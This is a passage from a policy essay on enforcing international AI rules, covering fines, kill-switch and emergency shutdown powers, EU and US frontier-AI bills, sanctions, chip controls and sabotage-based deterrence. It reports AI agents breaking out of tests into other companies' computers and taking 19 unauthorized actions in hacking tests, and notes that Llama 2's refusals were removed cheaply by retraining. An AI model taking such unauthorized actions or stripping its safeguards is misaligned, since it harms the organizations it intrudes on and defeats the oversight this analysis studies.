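Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology executives' warnings about it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether international law should be used to govern AI at all, even if some international governance is desirable.

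One answer is that the UN should build norms and leave technical regulation to others. Most UN members have no frontier developer and little expertise in testing one, and agreements among nearly 200 states take years, during which better algorithms may make a compute limit obsolete. A norm such as "warn other countries about serious incidents" lasts much longer. Technical bodies outside the UN also have a good record. The International Organization for Standardization has published more than 24,500 standards, and ICANN, a private nonprofit, manages the internet's domain names. According to Trager and colleagues, private bodies tend to be faster and more effective, while broad oversight by governments brings more legitimacy.

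Relying on norms leaves nobody responsible for finding out who violates them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program. A technical body run by a few allied countries could inspect its own members, but other countries would have less reason to follow its standards. The UN could still usefully work on norms and common definitions while a smaller group of states developed the checks, as long as that group included the United States and China.

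Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress toward global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The UN can act quickly in a crisis. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and set up a committee to monitor compliance. But inspectors and tested monitoring equipment take years to prepare, so states that want to verify an AI agreement in a crisis would have to start preparing beforehand.

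## Penalties, from warnings to sanctions on states

Once an authority has established a breach, it has to decide on a penalty. Most proposals start with mild penalties and keep harsh ones for serious or repeated violations. *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, explains why this can work. In the longest-lasting communities, a first offender typically received a small penalty, and penalties grew with repetition and with the seriousness of the offense. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone taking wood out of season might settle the matter for some cash and sake.

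Small penalties were enough because most people obeyed as long as they believed their neighbors did too. A light fine showed everyone that the guards were watching, without driving away anyone who had made a mistake or had a bad year. This reasoning applies well to declarations about AI, because late and mistaken filings will be common at first, and a company has a reason to hide its errors if it expects a ruinous fine for them.

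But Ostrom's villagers broke rules in small ways and met again the next season, and one extra cow doesn't destroy a pasture. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-weight model after its release, and a developer that completes one forbidden training run may not need a second. Penalties for AI should therefore depend mainly on how serious a breach is, even if it is the first. A late declaration might bring a reminder and then a small daily fine, a false declaration a large fine, and a banned training run an immediate order to stop. New York's RAISE Act instead bases its maximum fines on repetition, which suits late paperwork better than catastrophic breaches. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

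### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

$$p \times F > G$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the violation, $F$ is the penalty and $G$ is the gain. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. If the company has a 50% chance of being caught and fined, the expected fine is €300 million, or five and a half days of sales.

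Suppose that skipping a required test lets the company release a model two months early, which adds €1 billion in sales, half of it profit. The gain of €500 million exceeds the expected fine, so the violation pays. To deter it, the EU would need to raise the chance of detection above 83% or the fine above €1 billion, which is 5% of turnover. (The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, allows 10%, and 20% for repeat offenders.)

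Taking back the profit also helps. If a violator that is caught loses its gain as well as paying the fine, it profits only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

$$p \times F > (1-p) \times G$$

In the example, the left side is still €300 million, but the right side is only €250 million, so the same fine now deters.

The calculation probably overstates the penalty a company can expect under the EU's rule. Regulators seldom impose the maximum. When Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, the fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover, although the law allowed up to 4%. The probability $p$ also has to account for every step between the violation and the payment. If the Commission has a 50% chance of detecting a breach, and half of its cases end in a fine that survives appeal, the expected penalty in the example falls to €150 million. However, the formula leaves out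 the customers and staff a company may lose after a public finding.

A larger problem is that a developer may believe it is racing for control of the most important technology in history, and would then put $G$ far above any fine it could pay. The harm to everyone else could also exceed the company's total worth, so no fine it could pay would match the harm. For such breaches, authorities need penalties that stop the activity.

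### From a correction order to prison

The mildest penalty for a company is an order to correct a declaration or repair a safeguard by a certain date. Such an order is a small burden on an honest company and makes it hard for a dishonest one to claim later that it misunderstood the rule. The next penalty is publicizing the violation, which works best on companies that sell to banks, hospitals and governments, because these customers can be held to account for their suppliers. Publicity has little effect on a developer that sells nothing or whose investors approve of risk-taking.

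Fines come next, followed by loss of market access. In the example, if the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a six-month ban would cost it €2 billion in sales. Unlike a fine, the ban also threatens the source of the gain. But it hurts European customers too, and they will lobby against it. A company could also leave the EU and keep developing the same model elsewhere.

Suspending a model is a more direct penalty. A developer that serves a model from its own data centers can switch it off within minutes and restore it if the authority turns out to be wrong. Hospitals or power companies that rely on the model would need notice or a substitute. Suspension does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A suspension also needs to cover internal use, or the developer could keep using the model to develop the next one.

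Some American lawmakers want developers to prepare for such orders. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Representative Ted Lieu. The bill would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Fines could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. Daily fines have the advantage that the total keeps growing for as long as a company delays.

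Personal liability is at the top of the ladder because executives must serve their own prison sentences, whereas shareholders pay a company's fines. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their company's accounts, and one who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could likewise require a named executive to sign each declaration of compute and each claim that a model passed its tests. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, so companies might deliberately keep their executives uninformed.

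### The European Commission's first cases

The Commission can use most of these measures against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to comply with the AI Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order.

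Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and hear its defense. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections are sensible but slow. In a competition case about Google's shopping service, the Commission opened proceedings in 2010 and fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, and the last appeal ended in 2024. Those fourteen years are longer than large language models have existed, so the power to restrict a model quickly matters more than the fine.

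The first cases concern the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Constantin reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said requests to the makers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organizations in the EU, according to Stanciuc. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and it has not found either company in breach. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

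Both cases may depend on the disputed research exemption. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers argue that it doesn't cover break-ins that happened during tests. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The text of the Act partly supports each side. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's computers is no longer in a simulation. But the Act defines such testing as something done on purpose to gather data, and neither company meant its agents to get out. The Commission's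 case looks stronger for models that were already on sale when the tests took place than for those still only in the laboratory.

The companies could also point out in their defense that the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect, although the duties had already applied for a year. If the Commission loses on either point, developers will know that the EU can't penalize them for what happens in their laboratories before release, which is where the incidents that most worried governments in 2026 began.

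### Three bills in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, but its government already influences releases. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Informal approval is fast and evidently works, but it has no published criteria and no right of appeal. A foreign government can't tell what the company had to show, or whether the administration would treat a favored company the same way.

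*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
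| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

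None of the three is law. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican. The original FRONTIER Act also had sponsors from both parties, but its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not sponsored the revised version.

That original version gives the most detail on emergency powers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary finding would be enough for a provisional order. The power over internal use would close the gap that weakens the EU's position. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes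 legislation, puts the maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order at $10 million, with possible criminal charges. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $10 million in less than five hours, so almost all of the deterrent would come from the possible criminal charges.

The July bill would also have barred states from passing new laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

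The SAFE AI Act would set civil penalties and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Under the bill, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without showing that anyone at OpenAI had been careless, depending on how Congress words the final text. Such liability grows with the harm, unlike a fixed fine. The bill would also let CAISI, the government's testing center, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

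Companies are trying to shape the outcome. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Penalties for states

A national law works only if the government wants to apply it. If a government ignores a violation or commits one itself, the other members of the agreement have to penalize that state.

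| Penalty | What the other states do | States it would hurt most | Cost to the states that impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of shared benefits | Stop sharing models, safety research or computing time | Those without their own frontier developers | Very low |
| Listing | Publicly name the state as non-compliant | Those that need foreign investors and customers | Low |
| Trade limits | Refuse to trade in AI chips or services with it | Those that import chips or export AI services | Moderate |
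| Denial of chips | Cut off chips and the machines that make them | Those without advanced chip factories | Lost sales; the target builds its own industry |
| Financial sanctions | Block its banks and freeze its assets | Those that rely on foreign banks | High if the target is a large economy |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Suspend their own obligations | Rivals that the agreement was holding back | Loss of the agreement's protection |

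The IAEA has tried the mildest of these penalties. In 2007 its board cut or froze 22 of its 55 technical aid projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The aid was worth less to Iran than its enrichment program. An AI agreement could offer more valuable benefits, such as access to frontier models for medicine and science, but the United States and China can build such models themselves.

### The grey list

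The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses by a deadline and a "black list" of countries against which it asks members to take countermeasures. In 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

The task force can't fine anyone, but banks treat a listed country as risky and check customers from there more closely. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Many governments have changed their laws to get off the list. Pakistan was on it from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 measures.

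The lists constrain powerful states much less. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but did not list it. Russia lost its membership rights in 2023 after invading Ukraine, but members could not agree to put it on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The task force decides by consensus, so a few friendly members can keep a country off the lists. An AI list would probably be useful against a country that let unregistered data centers operate. To be effective, it would need businesses that lose money by ignoring it, as banks do with the current lists. These could be cloud providers, chip makers and insurers.

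### What made the Montreal Protocol's trade ban work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to those countries. A country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade ban with much of this success, because it removed the advantage of staying outside while others paid for the phase-out.

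The protocol's members treated one another more leniently. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, they restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Public exposure of emissions has also worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and the following year researchers traced about half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell without any trade penalty.

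In a 2024 statement, the IDAIS scientists suggested that states could similarly enforce AI safety rules on one another by "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". Chips are the best candidate for a trade ban, because a handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan control most of the supply. If their governments sold chips and chip-making machines only to members, most countries would have a strong reason to join.

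The comparison has limits because governments gave up little by phasing out CFCs. Industry had found substitutes at a modest cost, and a secret supply of CFCs gave nobody a military advantage. Trade restrictions work well for getting hesitant countries to join an agreement that requires little sacrifice, but they are less likely to stop a great power from seeking something it considers vital.

### North Korea and Iran

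North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. That year the council banned most of the country's exports, including coal and textiles, and limited its oil imports. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's exports fell by 86% in 2018. North Korea still kept its weapons, partly because it found other income. UN experts were investigating suspected North Korean thefts of about $3 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and 2023. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored the sanctions.

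Sanctions achieved more with Iran. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that paid for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2015 Iran agreed, in return for sanctions relief, to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. This suggests that sanctions work better when they cut off something a government needs, when its main customers take part, and when a specific concession will end them.

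The relief also has to be reliable, because a state that loses it has little reason to keep complying. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

Neither case is much like a dispute with a leading AI power. Iran's economy is a small fraction of China's, and the countries that sanctioned it could do without its oil. Freezing the assets of China's largest banks, or of America's, would harm the world economy, so a threat to do so over one training run would not be credible. Sanctions on a single developer, its executives and its suppliers are more plausible.

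### What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

The United States already denies chips to China, though not as a penalty for breaking any AI agreement. In October 2022 it banned exports of the most advanced AI chips and of many machines for making them. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China, such as the H800, and the US banned those a year later. It has since loosened and tightened the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

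The controls seem to have left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have. By Epoch AI's count, China has a little over 5% of the world's frontier chips, although some chips with unidentified owners may also be there. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, never money.

The effect on the models has been smaller. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on just 2,048 H800s by using them unusually efficiently. Chinese companies also had chips that were stockpiled, smuggled or made by Huawei, and they rented others abroad. American lawmakers are investigating one suspected route, a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told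 Congress in December that he had not known chips were being diverted to China through it.

Nobody can say how large the gap would be without the controls. China might have drawn level, or its companies might have felt less pressure to become efficient. The shortage may also do harm that comparisons of the best models don't capture, since companies need chips for experiments and serving customers as well as for training. Denying chips seems to slow a large, skilled country by months and raise its costs, but not to stop it. The effect will shrink as China makes more of its own chips.

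US controls on chip exports are fundamentally flawed as a penalty because China can't end them by behaving differently, and a penalty deters only if compliance avoids it. If the United States wanted to use chips to enforce an agreement, it would first have to sell them to China and then threaten to stop. Baker and colleagues suggest a first step toward this. If exporters could verify how customers use their chips, conditions on use could replace bans on whole countries, and chip companies would regain some sales.

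China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals, which car, chip and weapons makers need and whose supply it dominates. China and the United States then agreed to suspend some of their measures against each other. A chip embargo imposed under an international agreement could easily start another round of retaliation.

### Suspending the agreement

States can also respond to a serious breach by suspending their own obligations. Suspension needs no vote or trade barrier, and international law allows it after a "material breach" of a treaty. It also deprives a violator of the advantage it wanted. If China secretly trained a model above an agreed limit to get ahead of the United States, it would lose most of the benefit once American developers could exceed the limit too.

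However, if the limit was there to prevent a catastrophe, suspending it increases the danger for everyone, including the state that suspends it. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned. Russia kept its missile, and both countries were free to build more. It would be safer for the injured state to claim one training run of the same size as the violator's, under inspection, and then return to the limit. The threat of suspending the limit works only against states that expect to lose a race, because a state that expects to win might welcome the end of the agreement.

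### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a harsher deterrent. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, either by dominating them or by losing control of its AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and expecting this should deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

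Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as an insider spoiling a training run. Then come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally physical attacks. They believe this situation already exists, and that states should make it more stable by announcing in advance what they would attack and by building large data centers away from cities. They also favor inspections, which could reassure a rival before it attacked.

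Sabotage differs from a fine because it tries to destroy the gain itself. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of detecting a project in time, and a 60% chance of stopping it if it does. The project then survives with probability

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

A government that expected to dominate the world would find those odds attractive. Detection and sabotage would each have to work about 95% of the time to keep its chance of success below 10%.

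The most common objection to deterrence is that a rival's progress may be hard to detect. In the Cold War, each side could see a missile launch within minutes, whereas progress in AI may come from a new algorithm that no satellite can see. Koopmanschap and Barten found that a determined state might also be able to hide a site with tens of thousands of chips. In a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence doesn't need perfect detection. They argued that a bid for superintelligence would need huge data centers and many employees, and that the companies' security is poor enough for foreign spies to follow much of their work. This argument is fairly convincing for today's developers, but less so for a future in which AI systems do most of the research. The better security that many experts recommend would weaken it further.

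Critics also doubt that sabotage could be kept from escalating. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, so destroying one data center may only delay it. The computer worm Stuxnet is thought to have broken about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret nuclear program, and inspectors later missed part of it at Tuwaitha. If covert sabotage fails, a frightened government has to accept defeat or bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country. Supporters reply that cyberattacks can disrupt a project repeatedly without killing anyone, and that nuclear powers have generally avoided direct war with each other. They add that a state facing permanent domination would be tempted to attack with or without a written doctrine.

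The red lines are also unclear. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but no test tells governments when a project has become a bid for superintelligence. If the line is vague, a state may attack an ordinary training run or wait until it is too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus most on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and rapidly improve their successors. That is a better line than a quantity of compute, but companies already automate much of their research, and it is not obvious how little human involvement is too little. States could negotiate a measurable limit, perhaps similar to the human oversight that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require. Inspectors would then have to establish who had crossed it, so a stable version of MAIM would need much of the monitoring that its supporters might hope to avoid.

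## Which instruments are feasible when AI is spread across firms and countries

Every instrument needs either the consent of whoever controls a model, chip, building or market, or enough pressure to work without it. Which instruments are feasible therefore depends on where these things are and which governments would join.

### Where the developers, chips and factories are

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google's AI laboratory is based in London. Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, also train very large models. Most of the strongest developers elsewhere are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI in France, and Canada's is Cohere.

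The hardware is even more concentrated:

| Part of the supply | Main holders | Governments with authority over them |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in use | Mostly large American companies; China has a little over 5% | United States, China |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, roughly 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
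| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

China's share comes from Epoch AI's count of chips by owner. A 2025 Epoch study instead measured the capacity of large AI clusters by location, and found about 75% in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast China's share has changed.

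This concentration makes a verifier's job much easier. A registry of new chips could start from the sales records of perhaps a dozen companies, and five governments could together require those companies to hand them over. But the advantage may not last. Huawei already has its chips made in China on older machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

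### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models have the opposite effect. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies publish weights only for smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

DeepSeek-V3's published weights are easy to copy and run. The model has 671 billion weights, which fill about 670 gigabytes at eight bits each, so anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can copy them in an hour and a half. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to run the model, and renting one costs about $16 an hour, at $2 per chip-hour. Such a server falls below even the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s.

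Users can remove a developer's safeguards once a model's weights are published. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200. After release, a verifier can at best limit how many copies someone runs, because one server is easy to hide but ten thousand are not.

Control therefore has to come before the weights are released. The developer first declares that it intends to publish them. Evaluators then retrain a copy of the model for misuse and test it, since some users will retrain it that way. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking in 2025 before deciding to publish gpt-oss. If the results are worrying but not disqualifying, the developer can first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights some months later, when others have had time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

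Only the developer's home government can reliably enforce such a rule, and for most of these models that is the Chinese government. Its 2023 measures on generative AI don't require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before posting its weights online.

Epoch estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, which gives other governments some time. After about that long, an ability that first appeared in an American model might appear in a Chinese one, and anyone could use it if the developer publishes the model. The estimate measures general ability, so the lag for a particular skill such as hacking could be much shorter or longer.

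A general ban on open weights would have drawbacks. Xinhua reports that at the UN Security Council in September, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and called for more use of open-source tools. Open weights also make some monitoring easier, since a foreign institute can test the model without needing permission. A rule that blocks open release only for models that fail a misuse test would keep most of these benefits.

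### What governments have asked for

The broadest request so far is a joint statement that Norway and Finland launched in September 2026. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

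Reports differ on how many countries signed, but each count is probably correct for its date because the statement is open to new signatures. The Finnish page lists 22 leaders at the launch on 21 September. They are the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 2 November there were about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

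The countries that did not sign matter more. Stanciuc notes that, as of 22 September, these included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories at launch, but none of the launch signatories had a developer at the very front. The text also does not cover compute, inspections or penalties, and agreeing to "explore" does not commit signatories to any specific action.

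Two days after the launch, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company chiefs asked for more than most governments had. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share new vulnerabilities. He said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

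Yoshua Bengio, who called for licensing of frontier AI, rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He has a point about any single company's choices, but a company that stopped alone would not stop its rivals, and common rules would also bind less careful competitors. Many of the companies' employees want such rules. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff who signed the July letter on pacing wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, and did not ask any company to slow down yet.

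France, which had chaired the Council meeting, gathered a smaller group in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Five of the six states had already signed the September statement. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, and independent evaluation. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, which would make models much easier to compare. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese company, and the declaration sets no deadlines.

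Britain was not among the first signatories of the September statement, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that month that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a promising place to try because its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU. Meanwhile, on 12 November, Britain signed a nonbinding letter of intent with Norway on model testing and international oversight, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

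UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the tightest timetable on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That is enough time to agree on definitions and contact points but, judging by the two years that New START needed, not enough for inspections.

### Why Washington and Beijing hold back

The United States objects partly on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." The administration argues that such bodies would be slow and bureaucratic, and that free nations and companies will develop AI better on their own. Vice President Vance gave the other reason, that China may not pause if the United States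 does.

China argues almost the reverse. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold others back, a reference to American chip controls. China therefore prefers the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report released at China's World Internet Conference that proposes a UN-centered framework for frontier risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report.

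On 23 September Reuters still described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). But *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the worst risks while they compete over everything else. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that after the Beijing summit in May, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. By September both governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

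Some Chinese scholars also argue for verification itself. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, cites a British finding that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorized actions during controlled hacking tests. Dong works at Tsinghua University and doesn't speak for the government, but notably relies on a British institute's tests of American models.

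Neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into a data center. Such an offer would be much better evidence of what each would accept than a statement that AI must stay under human control, which a government can make without giving anything up.

### The EU acting through its market

The EU can set conditions for companies that sell to its 450 million people without anyone else's approval. Notices, incident reports, demands for documents, evaluations, fines and market restrictions all work in this coalition. The EU already has the legal power to use each of them, while most of the others would first have to write a law.

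Companies that sell in many markets may follow the strictest market's rules everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive. They can also withhold the product from that market. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.2 models under a license that denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the image-reading versions, which remained available elsewhere.

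EU rules don't cover developers that sell nothing in the EU, or government laboratories. They may not cover models that a company uses only internally either, depending on how the dispute over the research exemption is resolved. The EU also can't count chips or look for hidden clusters in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

The EU could widen its reach by recruiting other markets. Twelve of the 20 countries that backed the September statement at its launch are outside the EU, including Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. If they required the same notices and incident reports and accepted copies of the European filings, companies would lose far more by staying out of the combined market, and complying would add hardly any paperwork. This would require no new institution, but the EU would have to share confidential reports with non-EU countries, which the AI Act doesn't oblige it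 to do.

The EU also has leverage through ASML, a Dutch company, though it seldom discusses this in the context of AI monitoring. The Netherlands has not licensed exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. But it acted mainly at American urging, and export licenses are a national decision, so in practice this leverage belongs to the next coalition.

### The United States and its allies acting through chip supply

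A coalition of chip-making countries can attach conditions to every chip it exports. Avellar and Grunewald divide these conditions into checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what for, and look at methods that could be in place in about a year. The US export control agency, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald note that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

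The registry, location checks and customer checks by cloud providers work well here because they depend on a few companies in friendly countries. The threat to cut off supply also works well, at least against small and medium-sized countries. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative, launched in 2025, to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Its purpose is economic security, not arms control, but its members could use it to agree on a common chip registry without starting a new organization.

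China escapes, and it is the country this coalition most wants to watch. If the 1.1 million frontier chips that Epoch attributes to China are each about as fast as an H100, then at the usual 40% utilization they can do

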